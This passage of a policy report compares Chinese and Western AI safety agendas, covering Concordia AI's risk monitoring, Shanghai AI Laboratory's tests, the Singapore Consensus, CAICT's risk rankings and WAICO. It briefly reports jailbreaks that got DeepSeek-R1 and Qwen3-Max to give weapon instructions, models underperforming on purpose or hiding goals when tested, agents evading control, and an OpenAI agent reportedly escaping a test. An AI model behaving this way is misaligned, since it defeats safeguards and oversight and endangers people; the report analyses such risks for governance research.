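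The law also leaves open whether developers should slow down or safety researchers should speed up when safety falls behind. Suspension in the red zone would slow developers down, but most of the laboratory's work is on speeding up safety research. At WAIC in 2025, Zhou proposed five levels of AI, with stricter safety requirements at each level. An AI at the fourth level, which would outperform 99 per cent of human experts in many fields, should be able to reflect on its own behaviour as it develops. He also announced a group of projects called SafeWork. One checks code written by AI agents using formal verification, which means mathematical proof that a program does what it should. Another is a reasoning model that the laboratory trained with rewards for safe behaviour.

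This implies that companies could share methods that make models safer while keeping private the methods that improve capability, since they compete on capability and have little reason to share it. Every developer could then move closer to the line without helping rivals much. Zhou argued in 2024 for worldwide collaboration on safety and for sharing technology, but did not specify which technology. Huo Fupeng, the official who confirmed the government's support for CnAISDA, also cited the law as a leading Chinese example of work on frontier safety, according to Concordia AI.

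### AI safety as a global public good

The laboratory ends the introduction to its 2025 report by calling AI safety a global public good, and Concordia AI co-wrote a paper on that idea the same year. Economists call something a public good if one person can use it without leaving less for others and it is hard to exclude anyone from it. A published method for detecting deception fits this definition well, since a laboratory in Brazil can use it without making it less available to a laboratory in China. The benefits also fit, since a safeguard that prevents a pandemic protects countries that paid nothing for it.

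A developer that spends a year on safety tests bears the whole cost and gets a small part of the benefit. Safety research is a public good that everyone would like someone else to pay for, so companies and countries will tend to spend too little on it. This is the economic case for funding some of it jointly. Wei Kai of CAICT said at the 2024 forum that independent testers provide a public good that can lower the industry's safety costs.

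However, some of the most useful material does not fit the definition. If testers publish their questions, developers can train models on the right answers, and the test is no longer a reliable measure. Publishing detailed questions on pathogens would also be dangerous. A few trusted institutions would have to share this material privately, and the main difficulty would be agreeing on which institutions to include.

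Premier Li Qiang made a slightly different proposal at WAIC in 2025, saying that AI itself, and not just its safety, should be an international public good. That would mean giving more countries access to the technology, which is a reasonable goal but would not by itself produce safety tests.

### Concordia AI's monitoring, surveys and forums

Concordia AI runs the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which follows models over time. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, an early summary of its findings, says the platform is needed because companies' reports on their own models lack common standards and independent checks, and most outside tests are one-off exercises. The platform covers models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. It has a risk index for each of four domains: cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control.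 The laboratory's 2026 edition does not include biology or chemistry. The early summary reported sharp rises in all four domains over the previous year.

The 2026 reports were more mixed. In its first-quarter report, released on 29 May, Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. It launched version 2.0 of the platform at WAIC on 19 July and reported three weeks later that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold.

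The risk index can rise even as safeguards improve, for example if a model's ability to plan a cyberattack grows faster than its tendency to refuse. The new version of the platform may also account for part of the jump, since changes to the tests or scoring can move the index even when the models stay the same. A foreign institute would do best to compare models within one version and repeat some of the tests before relying on the trend.

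The May finding is probably the most useful for choosing joint research. Companies already have a commercial reason to stop their chatbots from giving dangerous instructions, since published failures embarrass them. They seem to be making less progress on agents that evade control, so researchers in several countries could gain more by working together on that problem than by writing another test of whether chatbots refuse dangerous requests.

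Concordia AI's survey *State of AI Safety in China* can help a foreign laboratory that wants a Chinese partner find out who works on a given topic, such as deception. Few other sources in English would help with this. The 2025 edition covers developments from May 2024 to June 2025, and the 2026 edition, published on 14 July, has an interactive website. Concordia AI also published a survey of AI safety in Singapore.

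Its forums at WAIC bring possible partners together. In 2024, Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies, called for shared definitions of terms such as "red-teaming", the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Qiao Yu of Shanghai AI Laboratory wanted international cooperation on testing because he thought researchers' understanding of the risks was still limited.

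According to Concordia AI, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment recommended "safety in parallel" before "safety by agreement". Technical and policy experts in China and the United States could compare good practice without waiting for national leaders to agree, which might take a long time. This is the suggestion that best suits what Concordia AI and the laboratory do.

Some of the meetings have led to written work. Concordia AI held a workshop on open-weight risks in Paris in 2026 and another in Shanghai that July, with the research group FAR.AI. In their November text, Tse and colleagues thanked the participants of both workshops, and thanked Stephen Casper, a lead writer of the Singapore Consensus, for his comments. At the main 2026 forum, Zhou, Xue Lan and Yoshua Bengio were among the speakers on open weights, global governance and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help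 build more capable successors.

### The China Media Project's objection

Late in 2025, Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and politics, responded to an article in *Nature* that urged other countries to join WAICO. He argued that foreigners should be less impressed by Chinese regulations, promises and discussions, which he said Concordia AI had helped to amplify, and should measure them against the safety failures they can observe.

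In English-language conversations, the China Media Project got DeepSeek-R1 to give what the project judged to be accurate instructions for making anthrax, fentanyl and several explosives. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max did the same in response to a jailbreak, a prompt that tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards. The jailbreak was about three years old. OpenAI had long since blocked it and closed the project's accounts after a single attempt.

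Colville's tests were informal. He did not report how many attempts failed, and he directly compared the two Chinese models with only one American company's. But he tried DeepSeek on DeepSeek's own website, where its additional filters were presumably active, so he was testing the product people use.

The laboratory's results from July 2025 largely support him. Its researchers tested 18 models, including an earlier DeepSeek-R1 model and six from Alibaba, and could not rule out the yellow zone for most of the 18 on biological and chemical risks. The warning from Tse and colleagues about fragile refusals also supports him. The objection is therefore stronger against Chinese regulators and companies than against the two organisations, which have published much of the evidence of failure. However, the laboratory's results do not confirm that Chinese models are worse than American ones, because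 it does not break down its headline findings by country.

Developers may not act on what the laboratory and Concordia AI publish, and neither organization can make DeepSeek, for example, fix problems. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) found no public safety framework from DeepSeek, Z.AI or Alibaba Cloud, four months after the laboratory and Concordia AI had offered them a model for one.

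Z.AI has since taken some steps on safety. In August 2026 it released its GLM-5.3 model in stages because of possible misuse. Selected security partners evaluated the model first, wider access followed, and the company published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Three months later it put its name to the open-weight framework. Tse and colleagues cite the release as good practice, but they rely on Z.AI's own statement, and three of the framework's eight contributors work for the company. The framework also makes recommendations for developers in general, but it does not commit Z.AI to a threshold for its next model.

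The main test of the framework that Z.AI helped write will come when a Chinese developer has a strong model in the red zone, because the developer would then have to keep the weights to itself. Colville doubted that China would stop releasing models openly, because Xi had promised to deepen open-source cooperation with the world.

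## Where do the Chinese lists match Western lists?

All the Chinese and Western lists compared here include testing AI models, and most include standards and red lines. They differ more on other topics. Some Western authors discuss how to check that a rival is keeping an agreement, which Chinese authors rarely discuss. Chinese authors give more space to poorer countries, jobs and children. The agreement on testing is also only partial, because Chinese and American testers often look for different things.

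### Who made the Western lists, and how?

The most systematic comparison is *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025). It covers 44 documents (30 Chinese and 14 American) collected in April 2024, mostly regulations, standards, company white papers and reports on new models. The researchers extracted 430 quotations, sorted them by type of risk and type of governance, and rated the overlap between the two countries on each type as strong, moderate or weak.

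They left out international declarations and think-tank reports, so their evidence comes from what each country says at home. This makes it a useful check on texts written for foreigners, such as CnAISDA's. The American half is dated, though. Of the 189 US quotations, 161 come from executive-branch documents, above all President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which the Trump administration has rescinded.

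Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) started from the research instead of the documents. For *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, they took four areas where cooperation has begun or has prominent supporters, and judged how risky each would be between rivals:

- **Verification** means confirming a claim about AI, such as how much computing power a developer used to train a model.
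- **Protocols** are written procedures and good practice, including standards.
- **Infrastructure** covers shared computers and testing software.
- **Evaluations** are tests of what models can do and how safe they are.

They concluded that verification and protocols would be easier to cooperate on than infrastructure and evaluations. They did not ask which area would do the most good.

In *Topics for track IIs*, an older list from IAPS, Guest and Williams (2024) looked for subjects that Chinese and American experts could discuss without spreading dangerous capabilities or revealing what their countries can do. They published it in May 2024, the month of the first official US–China talks on AI and nine months before CnAISDA existed, so it now mostly shows what seemed possible to discuss then.

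The newest evidence is a small survey that Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat, reported in ChinaTalk in September 2026. He asked seven former US officials who had taken part in talks with China, and six people involved in Track II or AI safety work, to rate twelve topics.

Like the Chinese lists, the Western lists share some authors. Saad Siddiqui was a lead author of two Western lists, and Kimmel took some of his topics from Siddiqui's comparison of documents. A topic that appears in several of these lists may therefore have come from the same few people.

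### A joint text from Singapore

Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) produced *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* around a conference on 26 April 2025, with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. The document is neither Chinese nor Western. Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin, both of Tsinghua, sat on the eight-member committee that prepared the first draft.

Thirteen other contributors came from Chinese institutions. They included Brian Tse and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, Lu Chaochao and Wang Jingren of Shanghai AI Laboratory, Zeng Yi and Fan Jinyu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Dai Juntao of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. The other six were from Tsinghua, including Dong Ting, presumably the CISS fellow who writes about disinformation. All the contributors took part as individuals.

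The committee based its draft on the International AI Safety Report and about a dozen other research agendas, including those from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, the British safety institute and the US standards agency NIST. Most of these are Western, so the draft is a better guide to what Chinese experts will accept than to what they would have put first.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) updated the text after a second meeting in May 2026. Its contributors included staff of Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei, none of which had staff among the 2025 contributors. Two researchers from CAICT, the think tank under China's industry ministry, also contributed.

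### Ten areas compared

In the table below, "named" means a text proposes work on an area or lists it as a topic, in recognisable words. "Implied" means the text names a broader or closely related topic, or proposes something that could hardly work without the area. "Absent" covers all other cases, including passing mentions. Each proposal is classified by the activity it would involve, regardless of its heading in the text.

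The CnAISDA column covers its six-point Initiative, and the CISS column covers the 2026 articles by Xiao Qian, Sun Chenghao and Dong Ting. The next column covers the risk frameworks and test reports of Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI. The table takes the areas of strong or moderate overlap and the recommendations from Siddiqui and colleagues, and the summary list of topics from Guest and Williams.

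| Area | Action Plan | CnAISDA | CISS | Laboratory and Concordia AI | Siddiqui and colleagues | Bucknall and colleagues | Guest and Williams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation methods | Named | Named | Named | Named | Named | Named | Named |
| Incident reporting | Implied | Absent | Named | Implied | Absent | Named | Absent |
| Cyber and biological misuse | Implied | Implied | Named | Named | Named | Implied | Implied |
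| Red lines and warning thresholds | Implied | Named | Implied | Named | Named | Named | Named |
| Interpretability | Named | Absent | Named | Absent | Named | Absent | Absent |
| Alignment research | Implied | Implied | Implied | Named | Implied | Implied | Named |
| Verification of agreements | Absent | Implied | Absent | Absent | Absent | Named | Implied |
| Standards | Named | Named | Named | Implied | Named | Named | Implied |
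| Capacity-building | Named | Named | Implied | Absent | Absent | Implied | Implied |
| Jobs and children | Implied | Absent | Named | Implied | Absent | Absent | Absent |

Another reader applying the same rule would probably change some of the "implied" cells. CnAISDA is marked "implied" for verification because it wants countries to be able to curb dangerous models, which they could hardly do without checking what others are building. The Action Plan is marked "implied" for red lines because its risk tiers need boundaries. Its rating for jobs and children is even more generous, since it rests on the plan's support for AI literacy among women and children. That support, which archive.mv includes in its summary, has more to do with access to AI than with protection from it.

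### A hard case: mutual recognition platforms

The Action Plan proposes "mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment" in Article 12, on capacity-building. PPC Land's *China unveils global AI governance action plan framework* quotes the article as calling on leading AI countries to support developing countries by working together on infrastructure, setting up joint laboratories and building these platforms. China Daily also presents the platforms as part of capacity-building, alongside joint laboratories and training, and discusses the plan's testing system separately, under security.

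Suppose Kenya's health ministry wants to buy a diagnostic chatbot that testers in Singapore have already examined. If Kenya recognises Singapore's result, it gains capacity without paying for its own laboratory. But the two countries must first agree on the test, who is competent to run it, and the passing score. Nearly all of that is evaluation work, so the table lists the platforms under evaluation.

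The choice doesn't change the Action Plan's cell, because Article 10 calls for a testing system anyway, but it does change CnAISDA's. The only testing proposal in the English version of CnAISDA's Initiative is also for platforms, and it appears in the point on capacity-building. If the table followed the headings, CnAISDA would drop to "implied" in the one area that everyone else names.

A foreign official who looked for testing only under the Chinese headings on safety would miss Article 12, which is the better basis for a joint project. Article 12 calls for shared platforms, while Article 10 does not make clear whether countries should build a testing system together.

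### The closest matches

**Standards** are the easiest match to act on. They appear in three of the four Chinese columns, and Bucknall and colleagues think rivals can write protocols together at fairly low risk, because the protocols would mostly record what both sides already know. Siddiqui and colleagues recommend talks on technical standards, in the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) or a new forum. The talks would exclude national security and focus on reliability, robustness and adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system fail. Companies from both countries increasingly sell AI products abroad, so they have a commercial reason to want the same rules.

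**Evaluation** is the area the lists most often share, but cooperating on it is more difficult. Bucknall and colleagues point out that a rival could improve its own models with the special techniques testers use to get the best possible performance from a model. They think joint work to improve tests of less sensitive abilities may avoid this problem. They also expect cooperation to be especially useful for testing models in several languages, because this takes knowledge of many languages and cultures. Chinese and Western teams each have language skills the other needs.

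**Red lines** have support from all three Western lists in the table, CnAISDA, the laboratory and Concordia AI. The Chinese government's plan does not mention them. An expert committee of the World Internet Conference, which China's internet regulator organises, went further in November 2025. Its report proposed emergency protocols that could include halting a model's deployment, according to Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China. Zeng Yi led the work with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, so this too was a joint text. The official summaries of the conference's opening and plenary sessions did not address AI safety, which suggests that the experts were willing to go further than the politicians.

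On **cyber and biological misuse**, CISS and the laboratory are the closest Chinese partners for Western authors. The central government has moved slightly in the same direction. A November 2025 white paper on arms control described the risks from combining AI with dual-use chemicals as "increasingly prominent". According to AI Safety in China, the white paper appears to be the first policy document directly from the central government to highlight this combination, but its sections on biological, nuclear and cyber issues did not mention risks from AI.

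The Chinese and Western proposals on **incident reporting** match unusually closely. Xiao wants officials to tell each other about AI failures through contact points. Bucknall and colleagues suggest first agreeing on what counts as an "AI incident", how serious one must be to report, and who should receive which information. These standards would settle several details that Xiao's proposal leaves open.

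The Chinese and Western lists also match well on labels that record where a video or image came from, though the table has no row for them. Xiao and Dong both want Chinese and American systems to be compatible. Siddiqui and colleagues recommend that the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry association that works on such labels, either admit Chinese companies or set up separate talks with them. Neither option would need a government agreement, so this work could start sooner than most of the other proposals.

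Chinese and American researchers already write AI safety papers together, independently of these lists. According to Bucknall and colleagues, China overtook the United Kingdom in 2017 as the main foreign source of co-authors for American papers on AI safety and has kept that position. Most American papers in the field still have no foreign co-author.

### What is rare in the Chinese lists

Only Bucknall and colleagues list verifying agreements, which they consider one of the best areas for rivals to cooperate on. They write that checking how developers use specialised computer chips could help show whether countries are complying with an agreement. For example, a limit on training very large models would be hard to trust without a check of this kind.

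Chinese authors may have had little reason to discuss verification, because much of what they propose would not need it. A government cannot really cheat on a workshop or an exchange of good practice. CnAISDA's red lines and Xiao's negative lists would need verification, since without it each side would have to take the other's word that it was complying. Kimmel adds a political reason. He thinks China is reluctant to offer the openness that arms control requires and may see such deals as a covert way to hold it back.

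Chinese experts have nevertheless accepted verification as a research topic when they write with foreigners. Song and colleagues count "certain verification mechanisms" among the areas of mutual interest, where competitors can share work without giving up much. In the 2026 text, Bengio and colleagues call for hardware that would let companies or even states prove they are keeping their commitments without exposing trade secrets. Five of the fourteen members of that text's steering committee work at Chinese institutions. Scientists at an International Dialogues on AI Safety meeting in Venice had also proposed verification. A Western institute that wants a Chinese partner in this field should probably approach individual scientists before approaching their organisations.

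The word "verification" can mislead because its meaning varies between papers. For Song and colleagues, it is a branch of safety engineering that checks whether a system does what its designers specified. Bucknall and colleagues use it much more broadly, to cover audits, the use of computing power and even the detection of AI-generated media. Dong's source labels would count as verification under this broader definition, but they would not help anyone check compliance with a red line.

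The Chinese lists also rarely include specific alignment problems. Guest and Williams listed methods to stop a system from seeking too much influence, keep several systems safe when they interact, and notice when a system starts to behave hazardously. Bengio and colleagues, whose list is more up to date, want tests that still work when a model realises it is being tested and hides its abilities or real goals. They also want developers to keep a model's written reasoning honest and readable so that people can monitor it.

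Shanghai AI Laboratory is the only Chinese author that works at this level of detail. For example, it tests whether models underperform on purpose. The others use broad terms such as "safety technology" or "malfunction". A Chinese official could use either term to fund alignment research, but also to fund ordinary software such as a spam filter.

The Western authors are cautious here too. Bucknall and colleagues do not include alignment methods among their four areas, and Guest and Williams chose only methods that would do little to make AI more capable. The same concern may explain why, in the table, interpretability appears in the Action Plan and Sun's list but not in those two Western lists. Guest and Williams note that interpretability research seems to have helped developers build models that can handle longer texts. The Chinese government is therefore asking for cooperation in a field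 where some Western authors would hesitate to share research.

### What is rare in the Western lists

Capacity-building appears in none of the three Western columns. Bucknall and colleagues come closest, saying that shared infrastructure could spread the benefits of AI more widely. Guest and Williams also mention sharing those benefits, but only when discussing how to keep dangerous AI from spreading to third countries.

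Part of the contrast comes from the choice of texts. The Western authors were looking for topics that rivals, above all China and the United States, could work on together, and neither country needs the other's help to build a data centre. CISS, which also writes mainly about the two powers, gives capacity-building much less room than the Action Plan does. Western governments have supported capacity-building in wider settings, including at Bletchley, so these three lists don't show that the West has no interest in it.

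None of the three Western columns includes jobs or children, and on the Chinese side only CISS names them. Western scientists do study AI's effect on jobs. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) has a section on the labour market, and China was among the countries that nominated advisers for the report. But the report assesses evidence and does not recommend policy, so it does not propose that countries act together on unemployment.

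The 2026 Singapore text gives child safety more weight than Xiao's article, which proposes no specific measures for it. The Singapore priorities include filtering images of abuse out of training data and removing a model's ability to "undress" people in photographs. The removal has to survive users' later changes to an open-weight model. The contributors consider the science fairly mature and see standardisation and adoption as the main obstacles.

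This strengthens Xiao's case for the topic. A country can set age limits for chatbots on its own, but it cannot stop people from downloading a model that a foreign company released without such safeguards. Chinese and American developers could share the filters and test each other's open-weight models for the problem. The work would be technical and have a clear benefit, and neither government would find it hard to defend at home.

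### What do negotiators think is feasible?

Kimmel asked his thirteen respondents to rate each topic from 1 to 5 for feasibility and for value. Feasibility meant the chance that talks between the governments would make meaningful progress, and value meant how important the topic was for reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable but disagreed about whether it would work. The former officials gave only two topics a feasibility above 50 per cent: nuclear risk, on which the two governments had already reached an agreement in 2024, and using new AI models to find and close security holes in open-source software. The Track II and AI safety group was more hopeful about nearly every topic and thought the topics more urgent.

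Four topics led when Kimmel combined feasibility and value:

- the risk that current or near-future models help someone make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons;
- biosecurity controls on models;
- risks from non-state actors;
- renewed talks on nuclear risk.

The first three overlap enough that they could form a single agenda item, close to the one Xiao puts first in her September article. Kimmel says they lead because experts can discuss these threats in technical terms and the two governments' interests generally align. Nuclear risk also appears on Sun's list, which begins with human control over nuclear weapons, but the Action Plan and Xiao's September list do not include it.

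None of the Chinese authors makes using AI to repair open-source software a main topic, although Xiao wants governments to tell each other about vulnerabilities in AI systems. Yet Siddiqui and colleagues found strong overlap on using AI to improve safety. Biden's order called for trials of AI that finds and fixes flaws in government software, and the Chinese company Tencent described using AI to predict cyber threats. The United States and China rely on much of the same open-source code, so a repair that protects an American bank often also protects a Chinese one. The topic probably deserves more attention than it gets in the Chinese lists.

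Thirteen people are too few to support fine distinctions between topics, and Kimmel found them through his own contacts and referrals. The officials had all worked for the US government, so their ratings partly reflect what Americans expect China to refuse. The difference between the groups may still be informative, because the former officials have seen talks with China fail for reasons unrelated to the topic. For example, China suspended talks on military matters, law enforcement and climate change after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022. The AI safety experts know the risks better but have less experience of such setbacks, and may well be too optimistic.

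### Do the same words mean the same thing?

The agreement on evaluations is weakest on what testers should look for. Siddiqui and colleagues found that both countries want standardised tests before and after a model's release, but that Chinese tests focused more on politically sensitive output and less on abilities that threaten national security. CAICT did test models on hazardous chemicals, but it treated them as prohibited content, grouped with gambling and pornography. Biden's order, by contrast, concerned how much AI would help someone build a weapon beyond what they could already find on the internet.

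The two approaches can give opposite results. A chatbot that repeats a dangerous recipe from a public library book would fail a content test while adding little danger. One that helps a user correct a series of harmless-looking laboratory mistakes might pass the same test, even though it adds far more danger. If China and the United States recognised each other's "chemical safety evaluations" without comparing the questions, each could approve models that the other would consider dangerous. Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests on errors in biological procedures are much closer to the American approach, so the difference is not strictly between countries.

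"Risk assessment" is another phrase that suggests more agreement than there is. It comes first in Article 10 of the Action Plan, which also covers personal data, but Siddiqui and colleagues put both risk assessment and privacy among the areas of weak overlap. External auditing had moderate overlap. American documents favoured outside auditors partly because they are independent, while Chinese ones tended to treat them as an option for companies that could not do the tests themselves.

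With "loss of control", a shared definition would not settle how much the risk matters. In November 2025, CAICT published a 58-page report on AI safety with a scheme for ranking risks. Its researchers considered how severe the harm would be, how likely it was and how mature the technology was. AI Safety in China summarises the results:

| Priority | Kind of risk | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| High | Risks already present in current systems | Severe and likely |
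| Medium | Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries | Less severe, but likely, with mature technology |
| Medium-low | Self-awareness and loss of control in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can | Very severe, but unlikely soon, with immature technology |
| Low | Uses still at the proof-of-concept stage, or threats of limited scope | Little present danger |

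A data leak thus ranks above a possible catastrophe. This ranking is a defensible way for a regulator to divide its time this year, but a poor guide to research, because scientists may need years to develop a safeguard and have to begin while the danger still looks remote. CAICT seems partly to accept this, since it also calls for long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

The ranking carries some official weight because four people from CAICT, the China AI Industry Alliance, the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security wrote the report, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. The report listed "value alignment lapses" among the unknown risks of fast-improving models. But CAICT's testing had been moving away from such questions. Its first safety benchmark, in April 2024, covered models' desire for power and hostility to humanity.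 An update in May 2025 reported only on hallucination, in which a model states false information as fact.

CAICT gave cyber misuse far more practical attention. It tested 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI and rated two as high risk and nine as medium risk. People without expertise got working attack code in 32.7 per cent of attempts. An American institute would recognise the method and the concern, so a joint project on coding models would start with much more agreement than one on loss of control. A joint project on biological weapons would be harder, because CAICT's report did not discuss them.

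CAICT is a member of CnAISDA, whose Initiative calls for work on catastrophic and existential risks, and two CAICT researchers contributed to a Singapore text that makes loss of control a priority. The same institution can therefore support work on these risks abroad and rank it low at home. This isn't necessarily insincere, because an international research agenda and a domestic regulator's plan serve different purposes. But a foreign institute should ask a Chinese partner how many people and how much money it has assigned to this work.

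The gap with the West is also smaller than "medium-low" suggests. Loss of control was not among the leading topics in Kimmel's survey either, although his ranking combined value with feasibility. CAICT's low ranking depends on its estimate that the danger is not close, so CAICT could raise the priority without changing its method if that estimate changed. It made the estimate eight months before an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, and before Xi Jinping called for measures to prevent loss of control.

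## Why do the Chinese lists give so much room to capacity-building and development?

Capacity-building separates the Chinese lists from the Western ones more clearly than any other topic. The 2025 Action Plan covers it mainly in Articles 4 and 12. Article 4 is about digital infrastructure and support for the Global South, the developing countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America. Article 12 calls on the leading AI countries to help the others through joint laboratories, training, shared datasets and platforms for recognising safety tests. The preamble describes AI as an "international public good" (Xinhua, *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2025), the phrase Li Qiang also used at that year's conference.

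Two months later, in September 2025, China proposed the AI+ International Cooperation Initiative, which has almost no safety content. It presented the initiative at a meeting on the Global Development Initiative, its framework for development cooperation. The full text, Xinhua's *AI+ International Cooperation Initiative* (2025), calls on countries to run five "campaigns" to use AI in public services, science, industry, culture and the training of skilled people. For example, they would use AI to help doctors diagnose patients in remote areas. They would also help people to "understand, accept and apply AI", a list that does not include testing it. The only mention of safety is a phrase in the introduction about development and greater security reinforcing each other.

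The National Development and Reform Commission and other departments issued a longer plan in July 2026, with eight areas of work. The Shanghai Municipal Government names five of them: data, computing power, open source, applications and digital talent. Brookings adds "security governance", which could equally be translated as "safety governance" if the Chinese term is *anquan*. The plan also calls for more cooperation under the AI+ Initiative and more capacity-building in developing countries. Most of the named areas concern the supply and use of AI, as expected from an economic planning agency.

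### Which capacity-building would make AI safer?

One way to tell safety work from general development aid is to ask whether a project would still be worth doing if AI never failed and nobody misused it. A data centre would be, but a course for people who test models would not.

Suppose Tanzania's cybersecurity agency sends four engineers on such a course. They learn to run published tests on a model in Swahili, and to record and report cases in which a hospital's chatbot gives dangerous advice. Back home, they might find that the chatbot refuses a harmful request in English but answers it in Swahili. Warning the developer would help Tanzania and the model's other users.

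The weather-warning system that Xi Jinping promised to thirty countries in July 2026 is general development aid. It could save many lives in floods and storms, perhaps more than the four engineers would, but it addresses danger from weather rather than from AI.

Most of the Chinese proposals fall somewhere between the two.

| Proposal | Source | Use for AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power and other infrastructure | Action Plan; July 2026 plan | Indirect, since testers need some computing power |
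| Joint laboratories | Action Plan | Depends on what they study |
| Shared datasets | Action Plan | Small, unless they include test questions in local languages |
| Platforms for recognising safety tests | Action Plan | Direct |
| AI in health care, education and industry | AI+ Initiative | None |
| 5,000 training places | Xi's 2026 speech | Depends on the courses |

The training places are the easiest of these to turn towards safety. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says China will offer them to developing countries over five years, or about 1,000 a year. Split evenly among the more than 130 members of the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, that is seven or eight places per country each year. That is too few to build an AI industry, but a tenth of all the places would train a hundred safety testers a year, including the first in some countries. Xi did not set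 aside any places for safety testers.

Some Chinese institutions do include safety in capacity-building. CnAISDA's sixth point covers testing platforms. Yao et al. want rich and poor countries to move from technology transfer to "capacity co-building", which includes safety evaluation tools, local computing, data governance and models for languages with little training data. According to Brookings, CAICT launched an initiative in Geneva in July 2026 for organisations worldwide to pool their evaluation capabilities and benchmarks.

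### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's largest project in this area is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Premier Li Qiang proposed at WAIC on 26 July 2025 (Cao 2025, China Daily). One of its three original aims was to connect supply and demand for AI across countries and remove barriers to the movement of talent and data, according to Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025*.

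On 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, 29 countries, including China, signed the agreement establishing the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes the organization as an independent intergovernmental body that should steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026): Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. By November, the Foreign Ministry counted 38 founding members.

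Article 2 of the agreement gives WAICO four purposes, according to an article-by-article review by Konstantinos Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean. The first three are to make AI available to all, to expand cooperation in a "non-discriminatory environment", and to bridge the AI divide. Safety comes in the fourth, under which members would address AI's risks together and promote "safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy" AI.

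Article 3 limits WAICO to civilian AI and lists its functions:

- matching supply and demand among the members;
- cooperation on capacity-building;
- coordinating AI strategies, governance rules and technical standards, and sharing best practice;
- cooperation on science and technology, and on open-source AI;
- promoting global governance and convergence with the UN's work;
- cooperation with other international organisations.

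By this account, none of the functions is specifically about testing models, reporting incidents or preventing loss of control. Safety work is most likely to enter through the third function, since members could agree on a technical standard for testing. The Council, WAICO's decision-making body, can also set up working groups, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, an article by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy. One of these groups could deal with testing. But SESEC lists WAICO's three priorities as capacity-building, matching supply with demand, and support for the UN.

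Limiting the agreement to civilian AI excludes autonomous weapons, which makes it easier to sign. The limit might also exclude AI-enabled cyberattacks by states, including the attacks on infrastructure that Xiao Qian wants China and the United States to discuss.

The Council would try to decide by consensus. If that failed, a decision would need a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting, with a quorum of two-thirds of all members. If all 38 signatories joined and had one vote each, 18 votes could be enough, and China would have no veto. Magliveras worries about the Council having too few members, because the agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. He writes that two of three members could then meet and pass a decision with one vote in favour. This is possible only if the other member abstains, since one vote out of two is less than two-thirds, but he is right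 that such a small body would hardly be a world organisation.

China's legislature approved ratification on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's text of the decision, and the Foreign Ministry said China was the first country to ratify. The Russian state broadcaster Vesti (2026) reported that Russia's government accepted the agreement later that month. If both countries have completed the formalities, one more ratification would legally establish WAICO. The Russian business site Klerk.ru (2026) reported that the agreement would take effect on 26 November, but it gives the same date for the Russian government's decree and may have confused the two.

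At a press conference on 9 November, ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China would now work to get WAICO operating, with a focus on practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South. The account of his answer in the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (2026) does not mention testing or risk.

### Can a country govern AI without having it?

Chinese authors argue that capacity-building and development are part of AI governance because a government without computing power or specialists can't examine the models that its hospitals and banks use, so it has to trust the developer or a foreign tester. It also has little to contribute when others write the rules, so the rules may not suit it. Yao et al. warn that developing countries could remain "data providers, market consumers, and rule adopters" for a long time. A commentary in the state newspaper Economic Daily, *人工智能全球治理重在行动*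 (2026), calls developing countries seriously underrepresented in AI governance and presents China's quick ratification of the WAICO agreement as a response.

The argument is partly right, but many countries that build no aircraft still regulate aviation. They employ inspectors, keep accident records and rely on certificates from countries with bigger regulators. Similarly, a country that wants to govern AI needs people who can test models and read other countries' test reports far more than it needs its own data centres. The argument therefore supports the safety-related items in the table much better than the rest.

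Chinese authors also treat unequal access as a danger in itself. Xi said in July 2026 that closer partnerships could help prevent "historical injustice in AI", according to Fortune (2026). The UN's scientific panel found that the United States has roughly 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent, as Brookings reports. The panel also said that the AI divide comes from a lack of capacity to influence how AI develops as well as a lack of access.

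That leaves China on the privileged side of the divide. If it gives Kenya free models and cheap computing, Kenya will have better access, but companies in the United States and China will still decide what the next frontier model can do.

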